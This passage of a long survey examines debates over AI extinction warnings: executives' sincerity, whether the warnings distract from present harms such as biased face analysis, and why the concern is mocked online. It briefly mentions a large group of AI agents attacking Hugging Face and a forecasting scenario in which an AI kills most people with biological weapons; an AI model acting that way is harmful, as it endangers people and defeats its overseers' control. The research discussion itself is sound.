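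One objection, made in a Current Affairs headline, is that people who believed the warnings wouldn't build the product. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that Anthropic's founders thought from the beginning that safety research required advanced models to work on. They also think other companies will build AI regardless. People who share their fears disagree about whether these reasons are good enough. Alexander argues against telling careful companies to stop on their own, while Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

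Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if his company stays in the race and 15% if it leaves. He stays if he is sincere, and he also stays if he only wants money, so an observer can't infer his motive from his decision. His motive would matter only if his company were speeding up the race, so that staying left the chance at 15% or raised it. A sincere founder who realised this would leave. But he makes these estimates himself, and a stake worth billions gives him a strong reason to keep concluding that the world is safer with him in the race, which he can do without lying.

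So the founders' sincerity may matter less than what they do when safety and profit conflict. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators and the six-week delay in training are some evidence in his favour. But neither costs much for a company worth $1.5 trillion, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus says that any real slowdown would have to cover the whole industry. Support for strict legal liability would be better evidence, because such liability would be expensive and wouldn't particularly favour large firms. So would support for a regulator that hired evaluators with no ties to Anthropic or its investors.

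A few private messages have also come out in court. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He had no product to advertise or regulator to impress, so the email is fairly good evidence that he meant it, though he was also proposing to start a competitor to Google.

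Anthropic also promised to put safety before profit. In 2023 Vox reported that the founders were handing control of the board to a group of experts who would gain little from the company's financial success. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as showing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule those experts.

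## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Even a sincere warning can do harm if it draws attention away from something more urgent. Many researchers who study AI's current effects on people make this complaint about extinction warnings, and it applies whatever Dario Amodei or Jacob Coxon privately believes.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs were wrong far more often about dark-skinned women than about light-skinned men. Five years later she argued that putting hypothetical extinction ahead of such harms diverts money and lawmakers' time from them. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of surveillance who runs the messaging service Signal, called extinction talk a "ghost story" that diverts attention from the problem regulators need to solve. Critics concerned with labour can point to Time's January 2023 report that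 Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

The strongest version of the argument starts with the limited time and money of lawmakers, editors and donors. Present harms have victims who can testify, and governments already know some of the remedies, such as audits, wage laws and limits on police use of face recognition. Nobody knows how to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, or whether one will ever exist. So a legislator probably does more good by spending an hour on biased hiring software than on superintelligence. Companies would prefer that she work on superintelligence, because a rule for future systems costs them little today.

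*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in The Intercept two days after Amodei called for slower development. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe and calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres, and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. But that opposition had grown during more than three years of loud talk about extinction, which suggests that the talk hadn't distracted people from present harms, though executives may have wanted it to.

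Even before ChatGPT, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues, according to interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. More recently, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the committee's view and argues, on behalf of poorer countries, that wealthy people's fear of extinction encourages investment in the digital economy while they ignore those already suffering. It also mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

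Extinction warnings could reduce people's concern about present harms, news coverage of them, or the effort and money that governments and donors devote to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, separates the evidence on individuals from questions about institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Such a gap could open even if the public's concerns did not change.

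### What happens to people who read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings draw individuals' attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views.

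One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. A distraction effect would appear as a negative number for immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses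 that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
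| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, though only one is statistically convincing. If reading about extinction changes people's view of present harms at all, it may make them slightly more wary of AI in general.

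The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 after adjustment. If real, it would be a mild form of what critics fear, since biased software might well seem less important when compared with extinction. But the drop didn't recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from that experiment's estimate and unadjusted p-value gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter. Hoes and Gilardi state flatly in their title and introduction that extinction warnings do not distract from immediate harms. That is slightly too confident, because their results section reports only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

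Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. That fits the polls in which far more Americans were very concerned about deepfakes than about extinction. It also fits the view of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) that extinction warnings haven't mobilised the public for long.

The experiments have two important limits. Participants gave their ratings after reading a few headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. They could also give both bias and extinction a nine out of ten, while editors and legislators have to choose between issues. A newspaper's only technology reporter could spend September on Coxon's resignation and drop an investigation into biased hiring software. Readers would then never learn what the software had done, even if they all cared about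 it as much as before.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

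### The argument about institutions

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the wider argument from articles by its supporters, including a 2023 editorial in Nature. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the debate about policy while asking to regulate themselves.
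- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Their best replies question whether extinction warnings caused the rise in investment or the prominence of executives. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the dangers, so extinction warnings aren't needed to explain their prominence in AI policy. And even if extinction talk did increase investment,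 some of the money could pay for work on present problems.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which is a fair verdict on the evidence critics have offered, but some of their counterexamples are weak. They mention that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. That shows a company responding to an embarrassment, but it is little evidence of what its lobbyists discuss with ministers. They also note that academics and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives, but signing the same statement doesn't mean they all got as many meetings as Sam Altman.

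They add that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady, judging by Google searches. The search analysis they cite found that interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most topics. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, seemed to rise too, and interest in AI and copyright seemed to fall. These estimates could be wrong if some other event affected both sets of searches. Interest in present harms could also have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

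Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, which anyone can do because it relies on public facts. The paper also concedes that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about discrimination might want companies to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

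### What journalists cover

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an OpenAI model to classify the harms described in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could count towards several categories.

Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms, and 31% covered malicious use, such as cyberattacks. About 20% covered discrimination and toxic content. Another 20% covered the safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as loss of control and extinction, so stories about rogue AI probably made up less than 20%.

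Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about catastrophe in that last category, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems. Yet 36% of the articles in right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxicity, compared with 25% in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, which isn't what Buolamwini studies, but their interest in extinction evidently didn't stop them from criticizing biased software.

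These figures make it hard to believe that extinction had taken over the news by 2024. They can't show whether it displaced other coverage, because they are totals for almost three years. They also leave out articles behind paywalls. A better test would count stories about a topic such as algorithmic discrimination in the weeks before and after the extinction statement of May 2023 or Coxon's resignation, then compare any fall with the usual ups and downs. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT wouldn't be enough, since its launch changed almost every kind of AI coverage at once. Nobody appears to have published such a test. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI.

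Industry news may take more coverage away from present harms than extinction warnings do. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 analysis in which nearly 60% of British news articles about AI focused on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If coverage is still similar, editors could make room for present harms by running fewer stories about product launches.

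### What governments work on

*Big bang, low bar* notes that talk of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Of the summit's four roundtables on risk, three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and one with harms to society, such as threats to democracy and civil rights. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit will naturally favour global dangers. That explanation is reasonable, but present harms still got a small part of the summit's limited agenda.

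A clearer example came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had originally planned to examine bias and misinformation, so it was giving up one of the critics' main concerns to concentrate on more severe dangers. But the government emphasised crime and national security more than extinction, and other British regulators were still responsible for discrimination.

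*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal laws, bills, orders and other documents about AI, with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. The documents rarely discussed environmental harm or the devaluation of human effort, which is roughly what Lennard would expect. They also covered finance and health care less than national security, although experts rated those two sectors highly vulnerable.

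The subjects that received more attention were mainly the security, reliability and governance of AI systems. Risks from interactions between AI agents were among the most neglected. A few months after the period ended, a large group of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The neglected subjects therefore included some dangers that worry AI safety researchers and some that worry their critics.

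*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports similar results for more than 950 documents, with the devaluation of human effort again near the bottom. Both projects used a language model to classify the documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misunderstood the category "governance failure", so that category's high ranking in the map means little. It also cautions that the model tended to count risks as covered when documents hardly discussed them, and that most of the documents were proposals.

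None of this work shows whether bills about discrimination or labour became rarer as bills about catastrophe became more common. The collection also mostly leaves out general laws, so it would miss an anti-discrimination statute that applies to a biased hiring program without mentioning AI. A count of bills and committee hearings by subject and month would be better evidence, especially if it began before 2023.

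### Who gets the money

The few available funding figures don't suggest that organisations working on present harms lost support when talk of extinction became more common in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related public interests.

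These grants are weak evidence about the long run. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have planned some of these before extinction warnings became front-page news. The two organisations are also well known and may have fared better than smaller ones. But the figures count against the simplest form of the claim, that donors who hear about extinction quickly stop funding other groups.

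Coefficient Giving, which spends much of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune, funds AI safety but also malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. If its AI grants displaced anything, they probably took money from those causes rather than from research on biased algorithms. Competition could be stronger for university posts and government research grants. Checking this would require spending records that separate work on catastrophic risks from work on present harms, and no such record seems to have been part of the public argument so far.

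### Can one law serve both worries?

The opposite argument is that concern about one danger from AI helps people deal with others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, which gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about AI already in use. Outside audits, compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protections could also help expose both discriminatory programs and programs their makers can't control.

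President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both worries. It required companies to tell the government about safety tests on the most powerful models, and it directed agencies to address bias, fraud and job losses. These were largely separate provisions, so the order shows that governments can pursue both aims, but not that one rule can achieve both. President Trump revoked the whole order, including both sets of provisions, in January 2025.

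California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is a harder test because both groups want its tools, including incident reports and whistleblower protections. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A screening program that wrongly rejected thousands of Black rental applicants, one at a time, would not qualify, and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill himself probably would not either.

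So SB 53 supports only part of the argument. Legislators could extend its reporting system to serious civil rights violations, but they would need to change the definitions, cover many more companies and find officials who understand discrimination. Someone who campaigned for the law to reduce the risk of extinction might reasonably fear that these changes would lose it votes. People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms can want the same kind of rule and still disagree about what a particular bill should cover.

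California's wider record doesn't show a simple trade-off between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because its focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. In 2025 he signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law requiring safeguards for companion chatbots. He also vetoed a bill that would have limited how far employers could rely on software to discipline or fire workers. He objected that the bill was too broad, and business groups had lobbied against it. Employers' opposition is a likelier reason for its failure than distraction by fears of extinction.

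## Why is the concern mocked, and why does the mockery spread online?

Some people answer warnings about AI with arguments about money or priorities, but many others just laugh. At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that, without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told Doocy his delivery was "quite something". When he pressed her, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she replied that the government had a comprehensive process in place.

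Doocy's line got a laugh because he could count on his audience not to be frightened. Reporters had asked about a school shooting in Nashville earlier in the same briefing, and nobody joked about that. Some of the reporters were probably also laughing at Doocy's deadpan understatement, and the mood was already light because the previous questioner had asked about baseball.

### Who mocks the warnings?

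Left-wing critics of the tech industry tend to mock the warnings as science fiction. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a talk about *Hyperscale*, a book by the tech critic Paris Marx. Wennerberg asked why people who campaign against extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres, and the audience laughed. He also quotes Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" and thinks companies use it to hype their products.

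Wennerberg, who published his account on 11 November, concludes that very few people outside the doomers' own circle take them seriously. One laugh isn't enough evidence for that, because people who go to hear a critic of the industry are not a representative sample of the public. In YouGov's poll that spring, 45% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned.

Some critics find predictions of doom and of utopia equally ridiculous. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) treats the two camps as rival sects that both expect language models to gain "god-like powers" and disagree only about whether a golden age or extermination will follow.

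Accelerationists object to the delay that fear might cause. They mock doomers for having too little faith in technology, unlike left-wing critics, who mock them for believing too much of what tech companies say. Many accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, an online movement that appeared in 2022 and became widely known the next year. They call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. Marc Andreessen, in the 2023 essay that divided supporters of AI regulation into Baptists and bootleggers, also called the concern a cult and wrote that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

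AI researchers who consider the scenario absurd usually joke about timing. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's main AI research group, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun wrote in 2024 that before urgently working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, we would need a hint of how to design one smarter than a house cat. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the probability of doom as below 1%, so he may think it negligible without ruling it out. These jokes rest on the claim that the danger is too remote to work on usefully, which people can recheck as AI systems improve.

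Some people in Silicon Valley treat caution as embarrassing, according to Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some start-ups compete to sound reckless, such as Mechanize, which promises to replace all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". A man at a workshop told her that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running the show. Someone with this view has an unusual reason to find fear of extinction silly, but Sun doesn't think the view is common in the AI companies.

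Other people mock the warnings while sharing the fear. In *We Did Warn You*, a satire published on Substack in December 2026, a few survivors in a Canadian forest in 2031 listen to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei broadcasting from a luxurious island. The two men recommend their own essays from 2026 and explain that nobody could be certain what anyone else was developing, so "for reasons of safety, we continued developing". Altman breaks off to discuss lunch, which is lobster. In the introduction, the satirist says that the executives' fears are probably genuine and puts the odds of things going horribly wrong at about 50/50. So people who share jokes like this one may be laughing at the executives without doubting the danger.

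### What makes the warnings sound funny?

Nobody appears to have tested what makes people laugh at AI risk, for instance by having listeners hear the same warning in either a calm or a frightened voice. Most of the explanations below come from the mockers themselves, so they are good evidence of what mockers say they object to, but people don't always know why they find something funny. Experiments on other subjects support a few of the explanations, but those results can only suggest what might happen with AI.

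Killer machines are familiar from films. The blog West Coast Stat Views traces the idea back at least to "Dial F for Frankenstein", a story that Arthur C. Clarke published in Playboy in January 1965. In such stories, a complex enough system suddenly becomes intelligent and acquires human traits such as vengefulness and a desire to dominate. The blog complains that rich and powerful people now believe in something that writers invented because stories need villains.

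Dismissing the concern as science fiction is unfair to the better arguments for it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave their warnings before Clarke's story appeared, and a system that gathers resources to reach its goal need not be vengeful. But someone who hears only that AI will kill us all will probably think of *The Terminator* before the speaker gets to the argument. Films may also make the danger easier to imagine, so it isn't clear whether they produce more mockery or more worry.

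*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, comes closest to counting such explanations. Two speakers argued that fiction and culture condition people to fear AI, one blamed men's anxiety about their status, and one compared talk of doom to the birth of a new religion. These counts don't measure how often films or religion prompt jokes about AI risk.

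Many doomers also sound far too calm. Wennerberg thinks Evan Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing "a fun little factoid" when he put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. In a long, heavily qualified post in November 2026, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year, because people would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting chaos. Wennerberg believes both men are sincere, but says that he and most other people would be out of their minds if they thought extinction was anywhere near that likely.

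Doocy got his laugh from the same mismatch, by saying that the death of everyone on Earth "does not sound good". But calmness is weak evidence of insincerity. Cancer doctors calmly discuss their patients' chances of dying, and nobody thinks they are insincere. Patients have learned to expect this manner from doctors, but most people have never met anyone whose job is to think about extinction.

Showing more emotion also has a drawback. Wennerberg writes that members of the protest group Stop AI clearly believe their own message, because they have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, but that they also seem to have been driven "a little bit mad".

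The complaint that doomers build what they fear is easier to defend. Wennerberg imagines Hubinger coping with a possible apocalypse by becoming a safety lead at a major AI company. Hubinger could answer that someone has to do safety work where the most capable models are, but that takes longer to explain than the joke. Research on climate change suggests that audiences care about such contradictions. In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber reported that people found a climate researcher less credible, and were less willing to follow the researcher's advice, after reading that he or she had a large carbon footprint. Safety researchers at AI companies may have the same problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

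People who say they fear AI look less sincere when they live comfortably. A blog post called *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* mocks an Asterisk article in which people who expect AI to end the world recommend hot showers, escape rooms and good whiskey. The blogger calls them "overgrown children performing a fear they don't really feel" and says that people who are truly frightened of AI go to town meetings to oppose data centres.

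People who sincerely think they have little time left may well decide to enjoy it. One man in the article says he used to be very careful with money and no longer is. If he is spending his retirement savings, he will lose a good deal if he is wrong, so the spending is some evidence that he means what he says. But only people with savings can do this, and the scene would irritate readers who can't afford their rent, however sincere everyone in it was.

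Doomers also use strange words and describe strange scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses an "SAR" (a superhuman AI researcher) that could lead to "RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In its Plan D scenario, an AI kills most people with biological weapons, and then robots scan the victims' brains. In Plan A, which the group prefers, people hold an "End Of The World Party" with champagne in 2040, before superintelligence arrives. Wennerberg suspects that some doomers secretly enjoy imagining such things. Doomers might reply that they are trying to be specific, but the vivid details give newcomers more to laugh at.

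The best-known example of this strangeness may be a 2010 thought experiment in which a LessWrong user suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known about it and not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make the idea famous as a joke about people who had reasoned themselves into fearing an imaginary computer. More ordinary jargon can put people off too. In a 2020 experiment, Hillary Shulman and colleagues found that people who read about new technologies in technical language felt less interested in science, even when given definitions of the difficult words, though losing interest is different from mocking.

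Some mockery may be a defence against feeling judged. Someone who says that everybody might die also implies that other people are wasting their time or helping to cause the disaster. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin found a similar defensiveness in a 2012 study of how meat eaters see vegetarians. Asked what came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, 47% gave at least one negative word, and their words were more negative if they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second experiment, people rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of meat eaters. An AI engineer who imagines what a safety researcher thinks of him might react the same way. This is only an analogy, but it would be easy to test by running the second experiment on engineers.

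Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Accelerationists use it for people they consider pessimistic, passive and hostile to progress, who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and "still be on the farms being peasants". The label is powerful where people admire builders, because it treats a disagreement about risk as a character flaw. Sun says it has been an extremely effective insult in Washington. She thinks technical research on AI safety has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Her account is more direct than any analogy with vegetarians, because she has watched people use the word about AI risk, but it is still one journalist's impression.

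Sun also thinks the news media are wary of AI because cryptocurrency was supposed to change the world and produced a lot of fraud. When she writes about what AI can do, her editors nearly always ask whether it's just marketing. An editor who was fooled by cryptocurrency has good reason to be suspicious of AI, and sneering at it feels safer than risking being fooled again.

### How do platforms spread the mockery?

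A joke about doomers takes seconds to write, and within minutes the writer can see how many people liked it. While running Twitter, Jack Dorsey worried about the popularity of "dunking," or mocking one's enemies, on the site. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) measured something close to this in American politics.

Rathje and his co-authors collected about 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by liberal and conservative news outlets and by members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. Software counted the words in each post that expressed emotion and those that referred to the writer's own side or the opposing side, such as politicians' names and labels like "leftist". The researchers then estimated how the number of shares changed with each additional word of each type, after allowing for differences such as an account's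 number of followers.

| Type of word | Change in shares for each additional word |
|---|---|
| Refers to the opposing side | +67% |
| Refers to the writer's own side | +5% (could be chance) |
| Expresses negative emotion | +14% |
| Expresses moral emotion | +10% |
| Expresses positive emotion | −5% |

Each word about the opposing side was associated with a 99% increase in sharing for posts by members of Congress and a 41% increase for posts by news outlets. General group labels, such as "right-wing", were associated with a 91% increase per word, compared with 43% for the names of members of Congress. "Doomer" is also a group label, so posts that use it may spread unusually well, though the study didn't include that word.

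When conservative news outlets posted on Facebook, each word about liberals multiplied a post's "haha" reactions by about 2.5 and its "angry" reactions by about 1.8, so laughter increased more than anger. For liberal outlets, each word about conservatives multiplied "haha" reactions by 2.9 and "angry" reactions by 3.3. Rathje and colleagues interpret the laughter as mockery, which seems right for most such posts, although some readers may have been laughing at the outlet itself.

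These are correlations, so they can't prove that naming an opponent makes a post spread. Outlets may name opponents most often when something dramatic has happened, and people would share such news anyway. Outsiders also don't know how much the platforms' ranking systems contributed, because the companies say little about how those systems work. Most people don't belong to a camp in the argument over AI as they do in American politics, so the results probably apply best to people who already call themselves accelerationists or tech critics.

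Later research suggests that what spreads online depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts from around the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more important after each event. A serious AI accident might also make people rally round their own camp for a while, though this is a guess from a very different kind of crisis.

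Much of the mockery is angry, especially when its target is an executive who keeps building what he says might kill us. Research on moral outrage is more relevant to this kind of mockery than to jokes about toasters. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues reported that each moral-emotional word in a political message was associated with about 20% more shares. Burton, Cruz and Hahn showed in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021) that such correlations may mean little. The moral model predicted sharing no better than a deliberately silly one based on the letters X, Y and Z in a message.

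The finding has held up, but the estimate is smaller. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original analysis on 849,266 new observations and found an increase of 15% per word. The average across 27 studies from five laboratories was 12%. Repeated correlations make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully answer Burton's objection, because some other feature of the messages could be responsible every time. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report experiments in which moral and emotional language made people more inclined to share messages. Members of the same side saw people who shared such messages as more loyal, but the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. If mockery works similarly, people may share a joke about doomers partly to show which side they are on.

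Approval may also teach people to post more of the same. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom security officers had dragged off a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, expressed in a way that blames someone or seeks to punish them.

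They found that when someone got twice as many likes and shares as usual for an outraged tweet, that person expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, but people can get this encouragement every day for years. The effect was weaker in people who had tweeted for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. People also picked up the habits of those around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, they depended less on likes in deciding whether to express it.

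This definition includes contempt, so a sneer at Amodei's island would probably count as outrage, but a gentle joke about *The Terminator* would not. Other research is more relevant to light humour. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, which is mainly about outrage, summarises evidence that content spreads more when it stirs feelings such as awe, anger or anxiety, and less when it makes people sad. Amusement seems to help too. In a 2012 experiment, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman found that people were more willing to share a funnier version of the same story. A long, gloomy warning about AI is therefore less likely to spread than a joke about it, even among people who don't dislike doomers.

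Users may also overestimate the hostility they see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they had felt when writing a message, and asked others to judge the same messages. Readers consistently thought the writers had been angrier than they reported. Someone who worries about AI could similarly mistake a passing joke for contempt.

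### What do people say about AI on Reddit, Bluesky, TikTok and X?

None of these studies was about AI, and research on how people discuss AI online has mostly not covered jokes about extinction. The best data come from Reddit, where *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a language model, checked against human judgement, to identify toxic posts about AI. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in communities about AI in general.

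The gap suggests that people are much nastier about AI in places built for argument, though those places may not be the cause, since people who enjoy a fight probably seek them out. The conflict is also over generative AI, and much of it concerns art and jobs. Counting toxic posts would be a poor way to measure mockery of AI risk, because the count would include an insult aimed at an illustrator and miss a good-natured joke about doomers.

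*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept the roughly 575,000 that discussed harms from AI. It was designed to classify the harms people describe, not the tone of the replies. These posts would be a good place to look for mockery of people who raise the risk of extinction, since they are already sorted and public.

On Bluesky, Attie, a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to build personalised feeds, became the second-most-blocked account within days of its launch. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of how people on such platforms reason about AI, warns that the labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" hide important differences. Some users may have blocked Attie because they hate AI, for example, while others may have objected mainly to depending on a large AI company. Likewise, the writer of a mocking post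 might reject the danger, distrust the company or simply like the joke.

*AI vs. Human Paintings?* (2024) analysed TikTok comments on pictures made by AI. One group of comments, with keywords that included "doom", expressed what the study calls existential fears, but the fear was that AI would surpass human artists, not that it would kill people. A researcher who counted every TikTok search result for "doom" as talk of extinction would badly overestimate how common such talk is.

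The claim that platforms amplify mockery of AI risk is so far a reasonable inference from politics. Nobody seems to have published a count of such mockery on X, where Hubinger and Shlegeris posted their estimates and accelerationists made "doomer" an insult. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes a study of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI, and another that sorts AI news into four narratives, including existential risk and effective accelerationism. Similar categories could work for posts on X. A researcher could collect every post that mentioned extinction in the weeks around Jacob Coxon's resignation, label the mocking ones by target, and check whether they got more shares than serious posts from accounts of a similar size.

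### When is laughter a good filter?

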